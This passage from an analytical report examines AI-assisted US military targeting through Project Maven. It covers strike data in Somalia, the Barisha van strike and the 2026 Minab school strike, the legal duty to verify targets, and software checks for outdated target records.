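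The increase had also begun before Maven could have caused it. Somalia had a record 29 strikes in 2017, up from 14 a year under Obama, according to older Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures in Airwars' archive. Purkiss (2018) reported that strikes in Yemen and Somalia together more than tripled during Trump's first year in office. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. After it arrived, the operators disconnected it for a time, so some strikes in the "after" period cannot have involved it.

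The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians may also be due to chance. Roughly 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, compared with at least 31 of the 153 later ones. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear about one time in four or five even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

The counts are open to question. The two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of only 91 since 2007 for deaths from declared or likely US actions. The new analysis therefore seems to include strikes less firmly linked to US forces. Official figures don't help verify the counts. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated that US strikes had killed between 71 and 139 civilians (The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*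 (2020)).

The Intercept doesn't claim to have shown that Maven caused the deaths. It acknowledges the other factors and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from the available cases. Its narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound, though the looser rules could also have hidden an improvement. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but offered no data from Somalia.

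A proper test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that did not. But the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified (Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of the article), and the military may not have the necessary records. In February 2024 US aircraft struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the strike that killed him, then said that the command had "no way of knowing" (Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026)).

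Newer data from Somalia will be harder to get. According to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, though it reported at least 104 strikes there in 2026 up to the end of November.

### The van in Barisha

One case has a published account of what Maven detected and what people did next. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. According to Shabibi, who credits Manson's book with revealing Maven's role, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

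Helicopter fire hit a van carrying three men. It killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat told NPR that they were labourers driving home from an olive press and had no weapons.

US Central Command rejected this account. Its spokesman said in 2020 that the van had accelerated after a helicopter fired warning shots, and that the men had then run towards the compound without raising their hands. An internal investigation classified them as combatants, although they had not opened fire and the military found no evidence of weapons (NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020)).

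NPR then sued for the investigation report, whose findings weakened the official version. US troops had watched the van drive 165 metres towards them without trying to turn it back. The warning shots landed about 15 metres in front of it, so even at 15 miles per hour the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. A pilot had thought a second explosion meant there were weapons on board, but investigators could not establish what it was. The investigators did not contact Barakat. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex setting out the evidence that the men were combatants, but Central Command later found no record of anyone writing one (NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023)).

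In 2023 the command still called the allegations "not credible". By August 2024 it was close to finishing a second review, which it said would finally determine whether the men were civilians (NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024)). According to Shabibi, the command never released the results.

If Barakat is telling the truth, the software may have correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and people misjudged what the men in it intended. But the detection gave the commander one more thing to judge in the dark, with about a minute between the van's turn towards the compound and the warning shots. Commanders will keep facing decisions like this with a more sensitive detector, and some of the vehicles it finds will be real threats that would otherwise have reached the troops.

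Kraus quotes a Maven team member who argued the opposite about a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians and did not involve Maven. The team member said those people would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. That is plausible where observers have overlooked someone on the screen. Computer vision is less useful when everyone can see the van but they disagree about what the driver intends to do.

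### The pace of the Iran campaign

In Somalia, US forces allegedly carried out an average of about six strikes a month in the two years after Maven arrived. In Iran, they hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson told Bateman that they had hit about 6,000 within ten days. Klare cites a White House count of 8 April of more than 13,000 targets hit within 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

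How much AI contributed to this pace is uncertain. Manson cautions that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Albergotti reports that the military's AI was mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list. AI may therefore have contributed more to finding targets after the opening strikes on prepared targets, but it would have helped with ranking and planning from the first hour.

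Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said on 11 March that AI tools helped "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", so leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. He also said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. A spokesperson told Manson that the tools helped generate "points of interest", the phrase the XVIII Airborne Corps had used in Ukraine. Stanley told a Palantir conference that users could now identify and attack a target within one system, and called this "revolutionary".

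Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions does not cover how much time they have for each one. Suppose, as claimed, that 20 people can match a 2,000-person targeting cell. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift on 1,000 targets, they would have just over 14 minutes of one person's time per target, for everything from checking the intelligence to choosing the weapon. With a staff of 2,000, each target would get 24 hours of one person's time. The size of the staff that reviewed the Iranian targets is not public, so this is only an illustration. Much of the saved labour was probably routine copying and formatting, but some of those 2,000 people would also have had time to ask when someone last looked at a building.

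Manson argues that the public can't judge the quality of human review until the military discloses how long it spends on each decision and how many separate sources it uses to check each target.

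## The Minab school strike of 28 February 2026

For most targets in the Iran campaign, nobody outside the military knows how staff checked the intelligence. The school in Minab is an exception, because journalists and human rights groups have spent months working out why American missiles hit it. The Pentagon has not published its own investigation, so most of the evidence about decisions inside the military comes from unnamed officials.

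The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("good tree") elementary school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army. The Associated Press, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), reported that the school was one of more than 30 of that name for families with ties to the IRGC or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers on the base, and others came from local families, including some from the Baluch minority. Boys had lessons on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, according to Airwars' record of the strike (2026), though news reports often call it a girls' school.

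### A headquarters becomes a school

The old target record was probably correct when it was written. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites a representative of an Iranian teachers' union who says the building was once the command headquarters of the IRGC compound. Satellite pictures compared by Amnesty show that in October 2013 a single guarded wall enclosed the whole compound, including the future school. By October 2016, new walls separated two buildings in the north-eastern corner from the rest, three new gates gave access to them from outside, and two guard posts were gone. In pictures from 2017 and 2018, the walls and grounds are painted like those of other schools in the area.

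Accounts differ slightly on when the separation happened. Defense One (2026) gives a range of 2013 to 2016. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter summary of a Bloomberg investigation from September, reports that builders had apparently finished the walls and entrances by 2017. The difference probably reflects gaps between the available pictures. Amnesty could not establish when the first classes took place.

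In 2019 an intelligence analyst studying possible future targets in Iran noticed that the site had become a school. The analyst's note never reached the official target database, Manson reported in the article that ИноСМИ translated. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst told one other person. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that word of the discovery did not spread far enough among intelligence and military staffs. If the analyst did tell a colleague, unconnected databases are only part of the explanation, because two people knew about the school and either could have pressed for a correction.

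Staff reviewed the site several times in the following years and left the entry unchanged. According to the New York Times, they were using pictures that nobody had updated for seven years. That would date the pictures to about early 2019, when the walls, the gates and the painted playground were already there. The age of the pictures therefore can't fully explain the mistake, since anyone who looked at them closely should have had doubts about the building. Perhaps reviewers used the pictures only to confirm that the building was still standing, or relied on the written record and hardly looked at the pictures.

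### The warnings before the war

In the last weeks before the war, Pentagon leaders repeatedly pressed junior officers to supply targets faster, three people told CNN in July, according to a summary by China's state news agency Xinhua. Analysts could not update every record in time, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to US forces. They did not update many lower-priority records, including the one for Minab. Some of these records contained intelligence that was ten years old.

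MIDB and MARS both marked the Iranian records as needing an update before use. The software for preparing targets also displayed alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the school strike.

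As far as has been reported, none of these alerts mentioned a school. They concerned the age of the information and applied to many targets, though the number is not public. A commander who saw the same alert on much of the target list would have learned little about which sites were dangerous to attack. Rechecking every target would have caused delay, but staff could have started with fixed sites in towns, where a mistake was most likely to kill civilians.

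It is also unclear whether Central Command asked the intelligence agencies to vet the Minab target, which US rules make optional. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, according to The Decoder. Albergotti reported that staff would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite pictures, but nobody has said whether they did.

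There is some doubt about what the record contained. In March, one person told the Washington Post that the building was on the target list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area; The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried the Post's article. Later accounts describe a naval base. An Iranian news agency's description of the school complex includes a workshop for furniture and household appliances, which might explain the word "factory", though no investigator has publicly made that connection.

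### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. At around 10:00, staff at the school in Minab started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Many families lived in villages outside the town and needed time to arrive. One father took his 10-year-old son home and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was on the way. He heard the explosions about ten minutes after leaving the school.

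The time of the strike is uncertain. A satellite picture from 10:23 shows the school and the base undamaged. Iranian officials gave the time as 10:45. A teacher who survived, Fooziyeh Zakeri, put the first missile at about 11:16, and an Iranian newspaper put it at 11:20. The later times fit better with the first social media reports, which appeared shortly after 11:30, and with the earliest smoke video Amnesty found, posted at 11:49.

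The number of missiles is uncertain too. Airwars records at least two, which hit the school and a pharmacy next to it, and Bloomberg's investigation also counted two. Just Security describes three missiles in rapid succession, and Iran's education ministry said the school was attacked three times. The Associated Press could not verify any number. Some accounts may include missiles that hit the base, where Amnesty International found damage to at least 12 structures. The closest one that US forces had targeted was about 74 metres from the school.

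Counts of the dead vary more widely. Senators used one of the higher totals in a July letter to the Pentagon, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

| Count | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | at least 157 | at least 123 |
| Senators' letter, July | at least 175 | about 120 |
| Iranian state media, as Cohen reported | 182 | 168 |

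The Airwars figure is the most reliable because its researchers identified all 157 people by name. They put the upper limit at 168. Every child on their list was 13 or younger. The prosecutor's count, which includes a six-month-old fetus, is close to theirs. It is more credible because it lowered an earlier official toll of 168 while the Iranian government was using that number as a slogan. The highest count, 168 children, is probably the old total for all deaths, which some reports changed to a number of children.

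### Whether the school was the intended target

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. CNN reported in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (KSL) that video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the IRGC base, and that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that the US Navy had fired Tomahawks at southern Iran that day. Amnesty points out that the missile in the video did not hit the school, and its researchers could not verify which weapon did. But within a week, the US military's first damage assessments indicated American responsibility, according to Cohen.

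President Trump at first blamed "Iran or somebody else". In June he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but suggested, without offering evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated".

Three days after the strike, an Al Jazeera (2026) investigation concluded that the targeting of the school was likely "deliberate". Human Rights Watch (2026) also concluded that accurate guided weapons, not stray ones, had hit the area. Both findings are consistent with later American accounts that planners aimed at the building, so the important question is whether they knew it was a school.

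The available evidence suggests that the people who planned and approved the attack did not know about the school. The official who spoke to the Associated Press said that the people who developed the target did not know a school was there. The official record still listed the site as military, and the missiles also hit buildings across the neighbouring base, as would be expected if the base was the target. Unnamed US officials have an interest in describing the strike as a mistake, and at least one analyst had known about the school since 2019. However, the same officials have described failures that embarrass their own agencies, and nobody has produced evidence that the analyst's knowledge reached anyone who planned or approved the attack.

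The second missile has added to the suspicion. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion a teacher and the principal moved pupils into the prayer room and called parents, and that the second missile then hit the room. This would have taken several minutes, perhaps long enough for someone to see the result of the first missile and fire another. But Zakeri, who was in the schoolyard, said less than a minute passed between the two, and an 11-year-old survivor said a few seconds. If they are right, the second missile was almost certainly on its way before the first one hit. The doctor may have mixed up events from before and after the first explosion, since staff had been phoning parents all morning.

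### Fewer people to look for civilians

In late 2022 Congress directed the Pentagon to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that works to reduce harm to civilians. ProPublica describes the work of Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist who joined the office in 2024 and led its assessments of civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut the office sharply, and Bryant told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its work on the outdated no-strike list.

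Across the department, staff for this work fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Such a review could have caught the error, because these specialists look at who lives and works around a target, and a current map or picture would have shown them a school. However, the record had been wrong for years before Hegseth arrived, and nobody corrected it while the programme had more staff. The cuts therefore can't explain how the error arose, but they left fewer people to find it.

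A team of ten working a 40-hour week would have had 24 minutes for each of the first day's 1,000 or so targets, which is too little to study every site in depth but enough to look up a building on a public map. One person would have had less than two and a half minutes per target. This is only an illustration, because the team would not have needed to review every remote radar station.

### The dispute over AI's part

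Suspicion fell on AI within days of the strike. Lawfare noted that the Pentagon's recent public quarrel with Anthropic had led to speculation that Claude was partly to blame.

On 18 March Albergotti reported in Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the strike. They said the compound was a deliberate target, probably from a list the United States had compiled over decades. By their account, analysts had overlooked the changes in the satellite pictures, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. An internet search would have found the school, which Reuters found when it scanned Iranian business listings. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the people who maintain the lists.

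Bloomberg's September investigation described a larger role for AI. According to Erfan, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite pictures and staff cuts. Staff had used Maven to cut the time needed to build and vet lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI" for the strike, goes further than these findings.

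Palantir told Bloomberg that other people were responsible for the data in Maven and for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers missed. Erfan thinks these functions fix the same gap that contributed to the strike. Adding them doesn't amount to admitting fault, since a company may add a safeguard after an accident that its product did not cause. But Palantir will find it harder to argue that identifying bad intelligence is somebody else's job when it sells a function that does this.

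The March and September accounts can be reconciled. Albergotti's sources mainly explained how the school got onto a target list, an error that probably occurred before Claude was part of Maven. The later findings help explain why nobody removed it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make decisions.

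Defense One concludes from the strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. That may well be true, but this one case can't establish it, because wrong strikes also happen when targeting is slow and uses no AI. In 1999 the CIA held three meetings about a single target, and the resulting strike still hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Responsibility depends largely on what happened to the age warnings when staff brought the records into Maven, which no public account explains. If the warnings appeared on the screen and commanders dismissed them, the failure was a human decision. If the warnings were lost in the transfer, staff would have seen what looked like an ordinary, current target, and whoever designed or configured the connection would share the blame. If Palantir describes its product correctly, the staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence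 were relying on a safeguard that the software did not have. That is also a form of automation bias, because they would have trusted the software when it showed no warning, although it may never have checked the age of the intelligence.

### Applying the duty to verify

The IRGC base was a lawful target, but the school was not, whatever the database contained. The law presumes that a school is civilian if there is doubt about its use. The legal argument is therefore mostly about the duty in article 57 to verify targets.

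Just Security concludes that the failure to verify was a violation separate from the attack on a civilian building. The school was a fixed site in an area that US forces could observe. Its conversion had been visible in unclassified satellite pictures for about ten years, and a check would have taken minutes.

Just Security notes that under US doctrine the targeting officers, their lawyers and the approving commander all share the duty to check targets. That duty weakens any argument that Central Command was entitled to rely on the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the classification. American lawyers could also point to the confusion of a war's opening days, when information sometimes goes unverified (The New York Times, 2026), but that defence is weak here because the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. If commanders also received warnings that the records needed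 updating, they can hardly argue that they had no reason to check.

A correct record would not have ended the planners' legal duties. The base would still have been a lawful target, with a school some 74 metres from one of the buildings that US forces attacked. Planners who knew this would have had to consider when to attack, for example at night instead of on a school morning. Amnesty International also faults the Iranian authorities for putting a school next to a military base. Iran thereby failed in its duty to protect its civilians, but an attacker must still take precautions.

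### From a breach of precautions to a war crime

A state can breach the duty of precaution through carelessness, but to prove a war crime, a prosecutor must establish a particular person's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally", which Just Security interprets as requiring both intent and knowledge. The United States has not joined the treaty, but many of its allies have.

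A commander who approved the Minab target without noticing the date on the record would be negligent and might breach the duty to verify, but would not commit a war crime. It would be a war crime if the commander had read the analyst's note from 2019, knew that the building was a full school and approved the strike anyway.

In the reported facts, which fall between those cases, commanders knew that the records were old but apparently did not know that this building was a school. That is not enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute, as Just Security interprets it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a less demanding standard in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, holding that a "wilful" attack on civilians could include a reckless one, in which the attacker knowingly takes an unjustified risk. Under that standard, a prosecutor could at least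 argue that bypassing the warnings was criminal, but would still have to show that commanders recognised the danger to civilians and not only that their records were outdated.

Before CNN reported the warnings, Just Security wrote that senior commanders were unlikely to be liable for their subordinates' acts unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. A general alert about old data is not such a warning, but evidence that a commander had seen the 2019 note might be enough.

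US military law offers a more realistic route. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty. A prosecutor must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to carry it out, but need not prove an intention to hit a school. Tying the failure to one person would be difficult because the 2019 note, the later reviews and the final approval involved different people over seven years. The article also applies only to service members, so it would not cover civilian leaders at the Pentagon who pressed for more targets.

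### The unpublished investigation

Whether any of these charges would hold depends on who saw which information and when. Customary law requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and so do the US military's own rules. According to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026), the military had opened a formal investigation by 12 March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, and would interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

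Admiral Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to lead the investigation, and the general submitted the findings in April. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. Central Command still had the report in July.

By early July, the military had also not ordered the third stage of its damage assessment for Minab, Cohen reported. Analysts usually assess the damage from a notable strike in three stages, and in the third the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. One of Cohen's sources said that Pentagon leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims of success. The agency's director later lost his job.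 A US official told Cohen instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years.

Central Command also gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved in the strike. Cohen's sources pointed out that other commanders, who were still attacking Iran, could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes.

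On 13 July the senators demanded the complete, unredacted investigation and a plan to prevent another such strike. Hegseth had said the Pentagon would release the report "when the appropriate time is right". After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report, which had been almost finished for months, until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By early December there was still no sign that the Pentagon had published it.

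## Software that looks for outdated target records

The military began changing its software before the Minab report came out. By September 2026, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the news site The Yeshiva World. Several of the changes use AI to look for errors like the one that put the school on the target list. There is a good argument for adding more AI, even though some officials partly blamed the strike on overreliance on it.

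### The case for more AI

Most of the evidence needed to correct the Minab record existed years before the strike, in a form that software could read. Erfan writes that a 2018 satellite picture showed a soccer pitch, assembly rows and playground markings. The school had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times. People had several chances to combine this evidence, but only the analyst who wrote the 2019 note is known to have done so.

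Albergotti reports that reviewers commonly asked for a computer comparison of satellite pictures only after noticing something odd. But the reviewers who most need help are the ones who have noticed nothing. The best case for AI is that it can repeatedly check every record with equal thoroughness, including the low-priority ones that analysts had no time for before the Iran campaign.

Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which still have horrific accidents but far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The comparison is weak because armed forces publish no figure comparable to accidents per mile. The closest substitute is Shabibi's analysis of Somalia, but Maven did not look for outdated records there, so the results provide little evidence for or against this use of AI.

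### How the checks work

To compare two satellite pictures, a program first lines them up so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground in both. It then corrects for differences in season, sunlight and camera angle, so that long winter shadows aren't marked as construction. The simplest method subtracts one picture from the other and marks every spot where the difference exceeds a set amount. Newer programs learn from pairs of pictures in which people have marked the real changes, and can label a change as a new wall or a new road. In the sharpest commercial pictures, a pixel covers ground about 30 centimetres across, so a garden wall may be only a pixel wide, though its shadow makes it easier to find.

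The program needs an older picture from the time when an analyst first classified the building. In Minab, comparing a 2013 picture with one from 2016 or later would have shown that the building had since been cut off from the naval base. Comparing pictures from 2019 and 2026 might have shown almost no change, because the building was a school in both years.

The program searches public maps, business listings and websites for anything at the coordinates in the record. A language model can recognise that a Persian web page belongs to an elementary school, but matching the page to the right building is harder. A listing may give only a street, or a point 100 metres off, and the Minab school was less than 100 metres from a building on the base. The school also shared its name with dozens of others.

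*How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026) found detailed and potentially sensitive information about American bases in the Middle East on public mapping platforms. But coverage varies by country. On some platforms anyone can add an entry, so an army could list its missile depot as a school.

Finally, the program compares what it has found with the function in the target record. If the record lists a naval building and the map shows a school, it flags the record. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for an automatic check like this against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing each anomaly. A program could also search the intelligence databases that aren't linked to the official one, where it might have found the 2019 note. That would take very little AI, but someone would have to connect the databases.

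### What the military added after Minab

Palantir's new functions recheck the intelligence behind a target and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use, according to The Yeshiva World. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so a check built into Maven could cover nearly every target in a similar campaign.

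Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself. If an analyst resolves a flag in Maven and nobody edits the database, the wrong entry stays there for every other system that uses it. The 2019 note failed in much the same way.

The published accounts of these changes give no test results, so it is unclear how many outdated records the new functions find, how many false alarms they raise, or whether they would have caught the error in Minab. Palantir also has a business interest in the subject. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's focus on civilian protection to the challenge it expects in a divided Washington. The functions may work well, but somebody other than Palantir should test them.

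### Earlier research on protecting civilians

Researchers proposed similar tools years before Minab. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on several thousand real incidents that researchers at CNA, a US defense research organisation, had studied. They suggested starting with four functions:

- **People near the target:** software watches the surrounding area and alerts operators who are concentrating on the target itself.
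- **Swapped vehicles:** software warns that the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one that operators were following earlier.
- **Protective symbols:** software looks for signs such as a red cross or red crescent.
- **Changes since the damage estimate:** software compares the pictures behind the estimate of civilian harm with newer ones taken for the strike, and points out details such as extra cars beside a building.

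The comparison with the damage estimate comes closest to a check for outdated records, but it might not have saved the school. If planners based their estimate on the seven-year-old pictures that reviewers reportedly used, the school would have appeared on both sides of the comparison, and the software might have found no mismatch.

Test results are limited here too. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, Australian field experiments showed that recognising protective symbols is useful, but the summary of their work gives no figures. The two researchers also reviewed the 2021 drone strike in Kabul and concluded that several of their proposed tools could have helped to prevent it. Reviewing a past strike is a reasonable way to generate ideas, but it is easier to design a tool for an accident when the cause is already known. CNA's *EMERGING TECHNOLOGIES AND CIVILIAN HARM MITIGATION* identifies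 12 pathways to civilian harm and warns that no solution will remove the risk completely.

RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) describes a training exercise in which a team discovered a planned ambush by analysing social media and steered soldiers away from it. RAND argued that the Pentagon should use the same methods to find civilians at risk. The example suggests that the military's priorities were part of the obstacle, since it was already trying out the technique to protect its own troops.

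Lewis and Ilachinski made the same complaint in 2022, when they saw no armed forces seeking new tools to protect civilians. The Pentagon adopted a plan that year that called for mapping civilians' locations in real time, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that forces still use targeting systems primarily to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

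Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, citing an unreleased Pentagon document, that as the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine, it scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Losing such records could make protective software harder to build, because developers need examples of past mistakes to test it on. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis (2025) argue in *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas* that good data also help armed forces identify specific risks to civilians while planning an operation.

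### An example with 1,000 records

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are outdated because the sites have changed. The software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site has changed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Site has not changed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are right, or about 27%. The software is still useful because only about 2 in 1,000 of the records it didn't flag are outdated, compared with 20 in 1,000 of all records before the check.

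If an analyst needs 15 minutes for each flag, reviewing all 67 would take about 17 hours, compared with 250 hours for checking every record. Two analysts could review the flags in one long working day, even at the pace of the first day in Iran.

On the other hand, 250 hours is one working day for about 31 people. The US military could surely find that many people before a war whose start date it helps to choose, so not having AI would be a poor excuse for failing to check a list of 1,000 targets. Saving time matters more for the whole database. In 2017, analysts had several thousand outdated records to update for North Korea alone.

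The result also depends on the analysts. If they wrongly dismiss 3 of the 18 correct flags, five outdated records remain instead of two. They could use some of the time saved to check each flag more carefully. At an hour per flag, the work would take 67 hours, still about a quarter of the time needed for a quick look at every record.

Developers can also make the software more sensitive. Suppose it then catches 19 of the 20 outdated records but wrongly flags 15% of the rest. It would raise 166 flags, which would take almost 42 hours to check. Finding one more outdated record would take about 25 more hours of work, which is worthwhile if the record describes a school.

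### What the software would miss

The comparison depends on which pictures are available. Satellites photograph some places often and others rarely, and cloud can hide a town for weeks from any satellite without radar. If nobody has added a picture to the archive since 2019, the software will miss any change since then.

Many changes in how a building is used are invisible from above. When a charity opens a clinic on the ground floor of a former barracks, the roof looks the same. Once bombing starts, families may take shelter in a warehouse within days, before any map or website shows it. The two missed records in the example could well be sites like these, and a person studying the same pictures would probably miss them too. Finding them would require other sources, such as people in the town or aid groups that share the locations of their clinics.

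Reviewers may also treat a record without a flag as safe. Some Central Command staff reportedly trusted Maven this way even before Palantir added the new functions, and reviewers will be more tempted to do so when a tool catches most errors. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, warned Albergotti about "short-circuiting critical human review". Better screen design would help a little. An unflagged record that the software has checked against last month's picture should look different from an unflagged record for which it found no recent picture.

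Some commanders see a warning and carry on, as senior commanders reportedly did before the Iran campaign. People will be inclined to ignore flags when nearly three in four are false alarms, as in the example. A flag that shows a listing for an elementary school is harder to dismiss than a notice that the record is old, but a commander in a hurry can still dismiss it.

### Warnings and hard stops

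A hard stop prevents the commander from simply proceeding. One version is an expiry date built into the software. Once the evidence behind a record reaches a certain age, the system does not send the target forward for a strike until someone renews the record. This would automatically enforce the cut-off dates that the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 rules already required.

A record's expiry date should be based on the newest evidence of how people use the building. If every review extended the date, a record like the one for Minab might never expire. Renewal should require a newer picture, a search of public sources, and the name of the person who checked both. Someone could still look at a new picture of a school and renew the record as a naval base. Software that flags the playground makes this less likely, which is a good reason to combine expiry dates with automatic flags.

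Renewing expired target records takes time. If 600 of 1,000 planned targets had expired just before a war, renewing them at 15 minutes each would take 150 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 13 analysts. If every renewal needed formal vetting by the intelligence agencies, the 600 targets would make 30 batches of the recommended size, and even an urgent request normally takes up to 48 hours. The commander could start the war later or start it with only the 400 targets that are up to date. Either choice may give the enemy time to move its missiles or fire them first. Planners can avoid most of this delay by renewing records in the months before the war, but only if they have enough staff.

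A single expiry period would not suit every target. Information about the location of a person, such as Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, who was killed in the first day's strikes, may be good for less than an hour. A strike on a missile launcher that is preparing to fire can't wait for an analyst to finish paperwork. A hard stop therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and commanders under pressure will be tempted to use it for ordinary targets. Requiring a senior officer to sign each exception and give a reason would discourage this and help investigators establish who bypassed a warning and why. Exceptions should be very rare for a building that has stood in the same place for years.

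Hudson argues that grave harm to civilians should trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account of what happened. These steps would have come too late for the children in Minab, but they could keep the same fault from causing another strike.

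## Israel's target-selection systems in Gaza

Israel has used software to help choose people as well as buildings as targets in the bombing campaign it began in Gaza after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. A person may leave home before the bomb arrives, so an expiry date measured in months, which might have caught the outdated record of the Minab school, would not help. Most of what outsiders know about this software comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, a news site run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes much of their account.

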